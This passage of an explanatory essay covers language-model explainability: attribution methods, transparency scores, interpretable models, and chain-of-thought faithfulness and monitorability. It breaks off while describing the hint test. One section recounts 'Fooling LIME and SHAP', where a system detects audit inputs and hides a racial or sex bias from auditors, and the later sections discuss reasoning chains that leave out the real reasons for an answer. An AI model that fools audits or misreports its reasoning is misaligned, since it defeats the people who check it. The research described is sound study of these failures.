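# Explainability and traceability as answers to the black-box image of AI

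## What is known and what is hidden in a language model

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly calculating which piece of text is likely to come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Journalists, lawyers and researchers often call them black boxes. Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025) use the term in *Explainability of Large Language Models*, arguing that people do not understand how the models' inner workings lead to their predictions.

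A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs an observer can see, but whose inner workings the observer either cannot see or does not understand. These two problems need different remedies. A company can publish what it has kept secret, but publishing won't explain numbers in the model that the company itself cannot interpret. Which problem applies depends on who the observer is and what they are looking at.

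### How a model produces an answer

The chat software first joins the user's question to the other text the model should take into account, including the earlier turns of the conversation and usually a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the company running the service places before the user's words. A program called a tokenizer then cuts the text into tokens, which are common words or fragments of words. "Explainability" might become "explain" and "ability". Each token has a number in a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands of entries or more, and the model uses that number to look up a vector, a list of typically several thousand numbers.

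The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Nearly all current language models use a design called the Transformer, in which every layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part. Attention lets the vector of one token take in information from other tokens. For each token the layer calculates a query, a key and a value, by multiplying the token's vector by three tables of learned numbers. It compares the token's query with the keys of the other tokens, turns the results into shares that add up to one, and sums the values in those proportions. With the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked into the matrices Q, K and V, the step that Atakishiyev and colleagues set out reads:

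Z = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Here d is the length of a query, softmax turns a row of scores into positive shares that add up to one, and Z holds the new vectors. In models that generate text, each token's new vector depends only on that token and the ones before it. In "The capital of France is", for example, the vector at "is" can contain information from "France". The feed-forward part then processes each token's vector separately, passing it through thousands of hidden units called neurons.

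Training fixes a language model's weights, which are numbers that stay the same for every user and every question. Activations are the numbers the model computes as it processes an input, so they change from one input to the next.

After the last layer, the model converts the vector of the final token into one score for each token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If the vocabulary had only three tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 67, 24 and 9 percent. The software then picks one token at random according to these probabilities. Before applying softmax, the software divides the scores by a setting called temperature. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises the top token's probability from 67 to 87 percent, and close to zero the software picks that token almost every time. The software adds the chosen token to the end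 of the text and repeats the procedure until it picks a token that marks the end of the answer.

Chance enters this process at the draw, and people sometimes blame it for the black box. According to Debevoise's *AI Explainability Explained* (2025), a law firm's guide to the subject, the outputs of language models are probabilistic "and therefore defy step by step tracing." That inference does not hold. Anyone who runs the model can save every activation and every random number, and can then go through the calculation one step at a time. (Rounding differences on busy hardware can spoil an exact repeat, but the saved record stays exact.)

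Nobody could read a full trace of a language model's arithmetic. A model with 8 billion weights, which is small by current standards, performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per weight for each token. A person checking one operation per second would need about 500 years for a single token, and would confirm only that the arithmetic was right.

### What the developer knows

For a model that it has trained itself, a developer has or can get all of the following:

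- The architecture, meaning the number and type of layers, the size of the vectors and how the parts connect. Its engineers chose these.
- Every weight, to the last decimal place.
- Every activation, for any input it cares to run.
- The training procedure: which data went in, what the training rewarded, and which later rounds of training shaped the model's manner and its refusals.
- The system prompts of its own products. Where another company (the deployer) builds a service on the model of the original company (the provider), the deployer usually adds instructions of its own.

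This inventory does not include the reason these particular weights produce this particular behaviour. The developer chooses the data and the objective, but training software sets the weights. It has the model predict the next token of a passage, checks how much probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and adjusts the weights very slightly to raise that probability. It repeats this over an enormous quantity of text.

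If a shop's ordinary software refuses a discount to customers under 18, a programmer can find the line of code responsible. A language model contains no such line. Suppose it answers one medical question and refuses another that is almost identical. Its developer can print the activations from both runs and see that they differ in a vast number of places, but still not know which differences led to the refusal. Atakishiyev and colleagues write that it remains unclear what gives recent models their abilities, which makes the models hard to debug. Researchers have learned to read some of the internal patterns, but far from all.

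### Three observers

Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016) distinguishes three reasons why an algorithm can be opaque. The first is deliberate secrecy by a company or a state. The second is lack of technical training, since reading code is a specialist skill. The third, scale and complexity for short, is a mismatch between mathematical optimisation over a very large number of dimensions and the way people reason. The paper came out well before modern chatbots, but its scheme also applies to them, provided one asks in each case to whom the system is opaque.

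A customer who uses a bank's chatbot faces all of these obstacles at once. She cannot see the weights or the system prompt, and she may not know whose model the bank rents. Even if the bank gave her everything it had, she could not make sense of the billions of numbers in the file. The bank could already write a plain-language account of the system's purpose and instructions, which would help her far more.

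A trained researcher who downloads a model with open weights, which the developer has published for anyone to run, can record any activation, change any weight, and put the same question to the model in ten thousand variations. But the download seldom includes the training data, or the system prompt and filters of any commercial service the developer runs on the same model.

Secrecy is largely not a problem for the developer, but some information is still missing. A company that trains on rented machines may depend on its cloud provider for energy figures, and companies that sell models to other businesses, such as IBM and Writer, report that they lack information from deployers about how intensively and for what purposes people use them. The model's scale and complexity are nearly as difficult for the developer's staff as for outside researchers, because both see the same numbers and neither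 has a guide to what they mean. The developer can run more experiments, for instance by studying copies of the model saved at earlier stages of training or by training a variant on different data. These help its staff investigate the model but don't give them a ready-made understanding of it.

Somebody else can see most of what a language model's customer cannot. The familiar statement that nobody can explain these models, not even their makers, is therefore a misleading description of her situation. It is true of the models' scale and complexity, though even there Joshua Kroll has argued that no system is wholly inscrutable.

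### How much of the opacity is non-disclosure

Researchers at Stanford, Princeton, MIT and Berkeley use the Foundation Model Transparency Index to score AI companies on what they make public. ("Foundation model" is a wider term that includes image generators as well as language models.) The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), assessed 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 cover how the company built its flagship model, 30 cover the model itself and its release, and 36 cover its use and the policies around it. Two team members scored every item independently and agreed 89.4 percent of the time. The companies could then contest the result.

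The mean score was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI earned no points for disclosing basic information about the model, such as its size, components and architecture. Every developer has this information, which is part of the inventory above. Companies scored an average of 15 percent for disclosing properties of the training data, such as its size and mix of languages, and 26 percent for computing power. Only IBM named the sources of its licensed data.

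Companies disclosed more about what is closer to the user. One group of four indicators includes the system prompt and the chain of thought, which is the intermediate text a model writes before its final answer. The average score for this group was 67 percent, and AI21 Labs, Anthropic and IBM met all four indicators. The indicators are not very demanding, however. A company can meet the one on system prompts by publishing the default prompt for a single distribution channel.

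Wan and colleagues note that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their training data, and that companies may regard their computing resources as a competitive advantage. But these pressures affect the whole industry, and scores within it vary enormously. IBM earned all 34 points for disclosing how it made its model, while Midjourney and Mistral earned none. The researchers conclude that the differences come mainly from the companies' own choices. Their data on AI21 Labs supports this. The company published the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its flagship model in 2024 but not in 2025, though it could presumably still have obtained the figures.

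IBM's example shows that near-complete disclosure is possible, but it may not be easy for every company. IBM sells to businesses, which ask where the data came from, and it puts the entire cost of its Granite 3 8B model at about 10 million dollars. A company with a far more expensive model and several pending copyright suits would give up more by publishing the same facts.

Open weights do not guarantee transparency either. As a group, the five companies with open-weight flagship models scored higher on transparency than the other eight. But the results page of Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) lists scores of 32 for DeepSeek and 26 for Alibaba, and Meta also finished in the bottom half. Each of these three companies satisfied only one of the five indicators on the properties of training data, by stating how much data it had used. A researcher can therefore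 download one of their models and measure what it does, but still learn very little about the data used to train it.

Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* reports that the index's average score fell from 58 in 2024, but acknowledges that the criteria changed between editions. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new and only 9 carried over unaltered, so the fall is not clean evidence that companies became more secretive. Cooperation did drop, with the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report falling from 74 to 30 percent. The research team had to compile the information for six of the 13 companies from public documents. The scores apply to each company's flagship model as of May 2025.

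More important for the black-box question, the index counts what companies disclose, not how well they understand their models. A company could score 100 and still be unable to explain why its model gave a certain answer, and IBM, which scored 95, is close to that position.

### Explaining, tracing and answering for an output

If secrecy and incomprehension are separate problems, their remedies need separate terms. Explainability, traceability and accountability are more useful as separate concepts, because each can exist without the others. *What explainable AI is, why it matters*, an undated essay on the OECD's AI policy site, instead treats traceability and accountability as concepts involved in explainable AI. An invented case shows the difference. An insurer's chatbot wrongly tells a customer that her policy covers flood damage.

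Explainability is the degree to which people can account for a system's outputs in terms that a given audience understands. The insurer has it, to some degree, if it can show the customer that the answer depended on her use of the phrase "water damage". Traceability is the ability to link an output back to the data, versions, events and human decisions behind it. The insurer's log shows which version of the model answered and that the software had supplied it with an outdated brochure. Accountability means that someone must explain and justify conduct to others who can question it and impose consequences, as the insurer must to a regulator that can fine it. The log may be perfect even if nobody knows why the model's answer was based on the brochure rather than the policy, and the regulator can fine the insurer whether or not anyone knows.

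The definition of explainability includes the phrase "a given audience" because, as the OECD-hosted essay points out, an account that is clear to a data scientist may confuse a judge. The right level of detail also varies. Debevoise compares this to explaining why you fell ill. "I was short of sleep and caught something at a crowded party" can be a correct answer, and enough for a doctor to work with, although it leaves out every immune cell involved.

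The comparison holds only if the short answer is true. An explanation is faithful if it matches what actually produced the output, and plausible if it convinces its reader. It can be plausible without being faithful. Suppose a program that screens job applications gives a candidate a low score and attributes it to her lack of experience. If adding ten years of experience leaves the score unchanged but changing her first name raises it, the explanation was plausible but false. A faithful explanation can also be implausible. "The score fell because the file began with two blank lines" sounds absurd but may be true.

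Debevoise does not resolve this difficulty. The firm argues that knowing the main factors is enough for most decisions, which is roughly what one can expect of a human decision-maker, and it imagines a résumé-screening tool that could name the two factors that weighed most. But it also warns that a language model's explanation of why it produced an output will almost certainly be inaccurate. That warning may be too strong, since Atakishiyev and colleagues say only that it remains unclear whether the reasoning a model offers is faithful to its output. Even on the milder view, the tool's two factors are useful only if someone has checked them by some means other than asking the tool.

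Different parts of an output's history also require different kinds of checks. For example, one of Debevoise's lawyers made the cover picture for the firm's post with OpenAI's GPT-4o in about 20 minutes on 16 July 2025. The firm can produce her prompts, the successive drafts and the record of a colleague's final approval, and can explain what the model is for and why she chose it. It cannot say which training data influenced the picture or why the model used that font.

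The firm distinguishes five kinds of explainability: process, design, data, model and rationale. For a language model's output, these reduce to the four questions in the table, with process and design falling mostly under the question of who decided what. The methods in the second column are not interchangeable. For example, an experiment on the input will not show who approved a launch.

| Question | Kind of method | What an investigator needs | In the insurer's case |
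|---|---|---|---|
| Which parts of the input mattered? | Post-hoc explanation: an account built from outside the finished model, for example by removing or changing parts of the input and measuring how the output shifts | The ability to run the model; some methods also need the weights | Does the answer change if the customer writes "burst pipe"? |
| How did the model compute the answer? | Mechanistic explanation: an account of the internal steps, which researchers test by changing those steps | Weights and activations | Which activations led from "flood" to "covered"? |
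| Where did the answer come from? | Provenance methods: searching the training data, checking the documents supplied to the model, looking for a hidden mark that identifies machine-written text | Training data, saved documents or the provider's detection tool | Did the wording come from the old brochure? |
| Who decided what? | Documentation and audit trails, meaning time-ordered records in which later alteration can be detected | The records of the provider and the deployer | Who approved the brochure, and who put the chatbot into service? |

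## Explaining an output by the parts of its input

An attribution method gives each part of a model's input a number for how much it contributed to one output. The parts may be words in a prompt, pixels in a picture or entries in a loan application. Papers on attribution call these parts features, but researchers who study activations use that word for something else. Researchers designed the best-known methods, LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients, mainly for programs that produce a single score or label, and most of the evidence on how well the methods work comes from such programs.

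### LIME: a simple formula near one input

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, or LIME. They reasoned that a model too complicated to describe as a whole may still behave simply in the neighbourhood of one input. To explain how a program classified a piece of text, LIME goes through four steps:

1. It makes thousands of altered copies of the text, each with a random selection of words removed.
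2. It runs the model on every copy and records the probability of the label in question.
3. It gives each copy a weight, which is larger the more closely the copy resembles the original.
4. It fits a linear formula to the recorded probabilities. The formula adds up one coefficient for each word present, may use only a few words (ten, say), and has to fit the heavily weighted copies best.

The coefficients are the explanation. In symbols, LIME chooses

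ξ(x) = argmin over g of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

where f is the model, x the input, g a candidate formula and πₓ the weights from step 3. L is the weighted squared error between the formula and the model, and Ω is a penalty for formulas with too many words.

LIME needs no access to the model's weights, and it can expose faults that are not apparent from the model's accuracy. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to sort newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism", and it classified 94 percent of unseen posts correctly. For one post, LIME showed that the prediction depended on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training posts, and 99 percent of those were in the atheism group. On ordinary web pages about the same two subjects, the classifier's accuracy was only 57.3 percent,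 compared with 50 percent for guessing.

Ribeiro and colleagues also tested LIME on classifiers simple enough that they knew which words mattered. These classifiers used at most ten words for any product review, and LIME found more than 90 percent of them. Nobody has a comparable list of the right words for a large language model. Ribeiro and colleagues also acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear formula if the model is strongly non-linear even close to the input. They describe LIME as fairly robust to sampling noise, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies the random sampling as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook.

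### Shapley values and SHAP

Game theorists use Shapley values to divide a team's winnings among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2017) applied them to models in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, under the name SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). SHAP treats the parts of the input as the team and the output as the winnings.

Suppose a language model reads a job reference and has to answer "suitable" or "unsuitable". The reference contains two phrases, A ("led a team of twelve") and B ("never missed a deadline"). An analyst notes the probability of "suitable" for the full reference, then replaces A, B or both with a row of dashes and notes the probability each time. It is 0.90 with both phrases, 0.50 with only A, 0.40 with only B and 0.20 with neither.

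A's contribution depends on whether B is already there. Adding A raises the probability by 0.30 in a reference without B and by 0.50 in one with B. The Shapley value averages the increases over the two orders in which the phrases can be added, so A gets 0.40. For B the increases are 0.20 and 0.40, so B gets 0.30. Together, these values account for the entire rise from 0.20 to 0.90. Deleting each phrase separately from the full reference would have lowered the probability by 0.50 and 0.40. These drops add up to more than the total rise because they count the joint effect of the two phrases twice.

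For any number of parts, the formula is

φᵢ = Σ over S ⊆ N∖{i} of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here N is the set of all n parts, S is a group of parts that does not include part i, |S| is the number of parts in S, and v(S) is the model's output when only the parts in S are present. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the n parts in which the parts before i are exactly those in S. The second is the change in the output when part i is added to S.

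Lundberg and Lee list three properties that an additive explanation should have. Its numbers should add up to the model's output (local accuracy), an absent part should get zero (missingness), and if a model changes so that a part contributes at least as much as before in every combination, that part's number should not fall (consistency). They prove that only Shapley values have all three. LIME does not guarantee all three. If LIME gave all four versions of the reference equal weight, its coefficients would also be 0.40 and 0.30, but its formula would predict 0.85 for the full reference instead of 0.90. A narrower neighbourhood would move the coefficients closer to 0.50 and 0.40.

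The proof assumes, however, that someone has already decided what it means for a part to be absent. Suppose the analyst now replaces missing phrases with a bland sentence about the applicant's duties instead of dashes:

| | Filler: dashes | Filler: bland sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Neither phrase | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| A only | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| B only | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Both phrases | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Shapley value of A | 0.40 | 0.10 |
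| Shapley value of B | 0.30 | 0.40 |

The ranking flips even though the model, the full reference and the answer are the same. The bland sentence helps the applicant nearly as much as "led a team of twelve", so A gets little credit by comparison. Both columns are correct, but they measure the phrases against different fillers, dashes in one and a dull reference in the other. A report that "A contributed 0.40" is therefore incomplete unless it states which filler was used.

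SHAP defines leaving out a part of the input as averaging over its possible values. To leave out a loan applicant's age, it takes the model's expected output over all people who share her other details. Data on such people are rarely available, so the software often assumes that the parts of the input are independent and fills in the ages of randomly chosen applicants. This can produce a 19-year-old with 30 years of work experience, and the model's output for this impossible person then counts towards the explanation.

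The other practical problem is the amount of computation. An input with n parts has 2ⁿ combinations of parts, so 20 phrases give more than a million. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that computing exact Shapley values is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP therefore estimates them from a sample of combinations. It fits a linear formula as LIME does, but uses weights that lead to the Shapley values.

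### Integrated gradients

Someone who has the model's weights can compute gradients instead of deleting parts of the input. The gradient of an output with respect to an input number is the rate at which the output changes when that number changes slightly. As an explanation, the gradient can miss an input that matters. If a score rises from 0 to 1 as an input rises from 0 to 1, then stays at 1 for larger inputs, the gradient at an input of 2 is zero, even though the input is the entire reason for the high score.

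Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, solved this by adding up gradients along a straight line to the input x from a baseline x′, a neutral input such as a black picture:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

F is the model's output, and α runs from 0 at the baseline x′ to 1 at the input x. In practice a computer approximates the integral with 20 to 300 steps. The results for all parts of the input add up to the difference between the output at x and the output at x′, a property called completeness.

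Integrated gradients and Shapley values can disagree even when both are calculated exactly. For a model that outputs the smaller of two numbers, moving from a baseline of (0, 0) to an input of (1, 3) raises the output from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first number, because it is the smaller one everywhere on the straight line between baseline and input, and a small change to the second would not affect the output. Shapley values give each number half the credit, because the output stays at 0 until both have risen. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result over the other seems "somewhat subjective".

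The baseline raises the same difficulty as the filler text. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) calls the choice of baseline an open research question. For language, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest replacing each word's vector with a vector of zeros. No word has that vector, and the points along the line generally do not correspond to any text either.

### What changes when the output is text

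Atakishiyev and colleagues describe a scheme for explaining a single output of a language model that includes attribution (for instance with SHAP), asking the model for an explanation, and having it work from documents that a reader can check. An analyst has to turn the model's answer into a single score before applying an attribution formula.

One approach keeps the original answer fixed, removes parts of the prompt, and recalculates the probability that the model would write exactly that answer. If each of 200 tokens has a probability of 0.8, the probability of the whole answer is about 4 × 10⁻²⁰, so the software adds the logarithms of the token probabilities instead of multiplying the probabilities. The result depends on the answer's wording as well as its meaning. Removing a sentence from the prompt may make "your policy excludes floods" less likely only because "floods are not covered"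 has become more likely.

Another approach lets the model write a new answer to each altered prompt and scores how similar in meaning that answer is to the original answer. This works even with a commercial service that does not reveal probabilities. However, it requires a second program to judge similarity, and that program's errors become part of the explanation. It also requires several answers per prompt to average out the random choice of tokens.

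The analyst has to choose which part of the answer to explain. A language model's input includes the words it has already written, so after "Your policy does not cover flood", the token "damage" is almost certain regardless of the prompt. An attribution for that token would give the customer's question almost no credit. An attribution for "not" would be far more informative. Scoring every prompt token against every answer token is possible, but a prompt of 1,000 tokens and an answer of 200 would produce 200,000 scores, which is too many to read.

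Attribution tools for language models reduce this load by working with larger parts, such as whole sentences or retrieved documents. They can remove random selections of these parts and fit a short linear formula to the log-probability of the answer, which is LIME applied to sentences instead of words. The analyst can then divide the few high-scoring sentences into phrases and repeat the procedure. Forty sentences have about a trillion possible combinations, so the scores are based on a tiny sample of them. Gradient methods need far fewer model runs but require access to the weights, which customers of closed services do not have.

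None of this settles what it means for a word to be missing. Deleting "not" from "I am not insured against floods" reverses the meaning instead of just removing information. Deleting "against" leaves an ungrammatical sentence unlike most of the model's training data, and any substitute word adds information of its own.

### Explanations that ignore the model

An attribution can look right and have little to do with the model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this on image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). A saliency map is a picture whose brightest points mark the pixels with the highest attributions. The researchers replaced the weights of trained networks, including Inception v3, with random numbers, starting with the layers nearest the output, until nothing learned remained. If a map stays the same throughout, it cannot be explaining anything the network learned.

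The maps from plain gradients changed, as they should, and so did those from GradCAM, which works from one of the network's last layers. The maps from guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values as it works back through the network, hardly changed. With integrated gradients, a bird's outline remained visible after the researchers had randomised many layers, because the formula multiplies by the input, which contains the bird. But the ranking of pixels from most positive to most negative stopped resembling the original almost immediately.

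In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained networks until the networks had memorised over 95 percent of the shuffled labels. These networks could only guess on new pictures, yet guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as relevant. The researchers point out that an edge detector, a simple program that finds outlines without a model, draws maps very similar to those of the methods that failed.

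*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) challenged part of this by showing that the outcome of the random-weights test depends on the pictures and the task. When pictures contained several objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed the test. This weakens the verdict on that method, but not the finding that people cannot recognise a faithful map by looking at it. Researchers still use the original test, for instance in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), where a new classifier's maps changed greatly once its weights were random. Passing is only a minimum requirement, because a map computed from the weights by an arbitrary formula would also change when the weights did.

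### Hiding a bias from LIME and SHAP

LIME and SHAP explain a model by testing it on altered inputs, which often look unnatural. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) showed how a dishonest company could exploit this. They built a program that judged whether each input was a real case or an altered copy. It sent real cases to a biased classifier that decided purely on race or sex, and altered copies to a harmless classifier that used an unrelated variable. An auditor running LIME or SHAP would therefore mostly be studying the harmless classifier.

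The researchers tested the attack on records of 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida (the COMPAS data), 1,994 US communities and 1,000 German loan applicants. With LIME, the unrelated variable replaced race as the most important one in every test case from the first two datasets, and replaced sex in 91 percent of the German cases. In one defendant's explanation, the coefficient for race went from −0.42 to zero. The attack was less successful against SHAP. When the harmless classifier used one variable, the attack succeeded in 84 percent of COMPAS cases, 100 percent of communities and 85 percent of German cases. With two variables, the attack succeeded in only 67 percent of COMPAS cases and 71 percent of communities.

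The detector in the version aimed at SHAP also misclassified some real cases as altered, so the program matched the biased classifier on only 91 percent of COMPAS cases, 80 percent of German cases and 75 percent of communities. The version aimed at LIME matched it on all of them.

The study shows that a clean LIME or SHAP report does not prove a program is fair when the company under audit has a motive to cheat. An auditor could still have detected the bias immediately by comparing the program's decisions for real black and white defendants. Slack and colleagues also found that the attack failed when the detector could not tell altered inputs from real cases, so more realistic altered inputs would make the attack harder. *SHLIME* (2025) is one recent attempt at a defence. Language models clearly have the same weakness, since a prompt with a third of its words missing is very easy to recognise.

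### When methods disagree

Two methods can explain the same output differently. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies who used such methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. One interviewee described a loan refusal in which bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

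All but one of the participants thought that the raw numbers of different methods were not comparable, so the researchers defined disagreement by what the participants actually looked at, such as which parts came top, in what order and with what sign. Their simplest measure is the share of the top k parts that two explanations have in common:

agreement = |top k of explanation 1 ∩ top k of explanation 2| / k

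If two explanations each list the five most important features and share three of them, their agreement score is 0.6. The researchers applied this and five similar measures to six explanation methods, eight predictive models and four datasets, and found that the methods often disagreed. They then showed conflicting pairs of explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which one they would rely on. In 86 percent of responses, the data scientists either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide. The samples are small, but the participants use these tools professionally.

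*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that the methods agree more, and letting the developer control how much they disagree. But two methods that agree can both be wrong, and the example with the smaller of two numbers shows that methods can also disagree when neither is wrong. A data scientist who knows what each method measures can choose the one that fits the question, but most of the data scientists in the study apparently chose on other grounds.

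### A limit on what attribution can reveal

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that attribution methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients, can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves. A method is linear if, whenever one model's output is a weighted sum of two other models' outputs, the first model's attributions are the same weighted sum of the other two models' attributions. The theorem also assumes that the model comes from a "moderately rich" class, a condition that neural networks easily meet. LIME is not complete in general, so the result does not cover it directly.

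Suppose a hiring model gives an applicant with 12 years of experience a score of 0.60, and would give her 0.20 if she had none. If experience is the only difference between her and the baseline, a complete method must attribute the whole difference of 0.40 to experience. With another year, her score might rise to 0.63 in a model that always rewards more experience, or fall to 0.55 in a model where the score peaks at eight years. The attribution is 0.40 in both models, so she cannot tell from it whether another year would help.

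The theorem establishes only that these methods can fail. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore recommend defining the question first and then running the model repeatedly to answer it. To find out whether another year would help, one enters 13 instead of 12. Counterfactual explanations, which name a change in the input that would have changed the decision, work on a similar principle. For the insurer's chatbot, one sends the customer's question again with "burst pipe" in place of "flood", many times over if the answers vary. The result applies only to that change, but the method requires no theory of what it means for a word to be missing.

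### Rudin's alternative: models that need no explainer

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks it is a mistake to rely on explanations of black box models for important decisions. In her best-known paper, from 2019, she argues that developers should use interpretable models instead. People can follow an interpretable model directly, as with a short decision tree or a points system, so they don't need a separate explanation that might not be faithful to the model. If a lender adds two points for a steady job and subtracts three for a recent default, the applicant can check the sum herself.

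Rudin's argument is partly empirical. In *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*, an interview with Scallan (2026), she recalls trying to predict weak points in New York's power grid from messy records, some from the 1880s. Her black box models recommended repairs that made no sense. When she switched to very simple models, the power company's engineers could read them and point out errors in the models and the data, and the simple models became more accurate than the black boxes had been.

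Rudin also offers a statistical reason. Whether someone repays a loan or commits another crime depends on much that is not in their file. Data with outcomes this noisy cannot support a very complex model, and Rudin says she and her collaborators have proved that simple models will then perform as well as complex ones under very general conditions. She calls the set of all models that fit a given dataset about equally well the Rashomon set, after Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. These models can differ completely, and when there are many of them, some are often simple.

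Rashomon sets also limit what any attribution can establish. A variable may be important in one good model and irrelevant in another that predicts just as well. If SHAP ranks income first in a lender's model, the ranking describes how that model uses income, not how income affects repayment. Rudin proposes examining the entire set to find which variables matter in all good models, in some, or in none.

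Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, make a similar case from law and philosophy. They call post-hoc explanations "insincere-by-design" because a second program produces them after the decision, and they may not contain the actual reasons for it. But they disagree with Rudin about accuracy, arguing that in some cases the most accurate systems cannot be interpretable. They think it is better to acknowledge this trade-off openly than to pretend that an explainer removes it.

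For open-ended text, the trade-off is severe. Nobody has built an interpretable model that can answer arbitrary questions, summarise a contract and write a letter as well as a large language model can. A points system needs a fixed list of variables with agreed meanings, and text has no such list. If the system assigns points to individual words, "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" get the same score. Rudin's statistical argument is also harder to apply here. Developers train language models on enormous quantities of text, and Atakishiyev and colleagues report that larger models substantially outperform smaller ones at reasoning and following instructions. Having many equally good models would help only if at least one of them were simple. Rudin's lab is working on interpretable AI-generated music, but that task is quite different from general conversation.

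This reply defends the use of opaque models for writing and reading text, but not for every decision that involves text. An employer could have a language model extract each applicant's qualifications and years of experience from the references, have a clerk check these against the documents, and rank the applicants with a published points system. The extraction would still be opaque, but the clerk could see its errors, and each applicant could work out her own score.

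## A model's own account of its reasoning

An attribution takes many runs of the model and someone who can interpret the scores. The insurer's customer can instead ask the chatbot, "Why do you think my policy covers flood damage?" and get a fluent explanation within seconds. Many current models also write a chain of thought before they answer. Both texts look like accounts of the model's reasoning, but only the chain of thought can have influenced the answer.

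### Writing before and after the answer

The reply to the customer's question comes after the answer about flood cover, so it cannot have caused that answer. The model produces the reply like any other text, as a likely continuation of the conversation, which now includes the answer. "Your policy includes water damage" is a likely continuation whether or not the policy influenced the answer. Attention lets the new text draw on vectors from the earlier calculation, so an accurate report is possible, but the procedure does not ensure one.

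A chain of thought becomes part of the input for everything the model writes after it. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that information in a Transformer passes from earlier layers to later ones and from earlier tokens to later ones. It can return to an earlier layer only through a written token, which enters the first layer again. A model with 60 layers can therefore apply at most 60 layers in a row before it has to write a token. With a chain of 1,000 tokens, the limit is about 60,000 layers. The chain works as a memory for intermediate results, like the rows of figures in a long multiplication on paper. The layers still do a great deal of calculation between tokens, and none of it appears in the text.

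Developers use reinforcement learning to train reasoning models, which write long chains by default. The model attempts many problems, and the training software strengthens whatever led to highly rated final answers. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) argues that this favours chains that help to reach the answer, without penalising what they contain. Korbak and colleagues warn that this separation between rewarding answers and shaping chains is imperfect. For instance, a developer may reward short chains, and training the final answers to please human raters can also change the chains, because the same weights produce both.

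### Does the answer depend on the chain?

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model's written chain of reasoning affects its answer by tampering with the chain. A model with 175 billion weights answered multiple-choice questions from eight collections, writing 100 chains for each question. The researchers then cut each chain short after every sentence and made the model answer at that point. If the model gives the same answer with no chain, the chain probably made no difference.

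The chain of thought changed the model's answer more than 60 percent of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10 percent of the time on three collections of school-level science questions. It raised the model's score on the algebra problems from 28 to 43 percent, while the model got 96 percent of the easiest science questions right with or without it.

In another test, the researchers inserted mistakes into the model's written reasoning. One problem stated that 30 percent of a population own a television and that 24 percent of those own at least four, so 7.2 percent of the population own at least four. The researchers changed 24 to 20 in the reasoning. The model then calculated 6 percent, which was not among the options, and chose a wrong one, so the written steps clearly influenced that answer.

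Lanham and colleagues also replaced chains with rows of dots, which did not improve accuracy, so the extra computing time alone could not explain why chains help. Rewording the chains made little difference, which is evidence against the phrasing containing a hidden code. Larger models relied less on their chains on most tasks, perhaps because they could do more of the tasks without writing anything. All these models predate today's reasoning models.

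*Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (2025) changed a model's weights to make it unlearn single steps of its reasoning. After unlearning certain steps, the model produced reasoning that supported a different answer, which indicates that it had used those steps internally. But people did not find the most influential steps plausible, so the part of a chain that convinces a reader most may not be the part that most influenced the answer.

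### The hint test

A chain can influence the answer and still leave out the main reason for it. To measure such omissions, researchers plant a reason of their own:

1. They put a multiple-choice question to the model and record the answer, say B.
2. They ask again, adding a hint that points to another option, such as a remark that an expert favours D.
3. If the answer changes to D, they conclude that the hint probably caused the change.
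4. They check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint as a reason.

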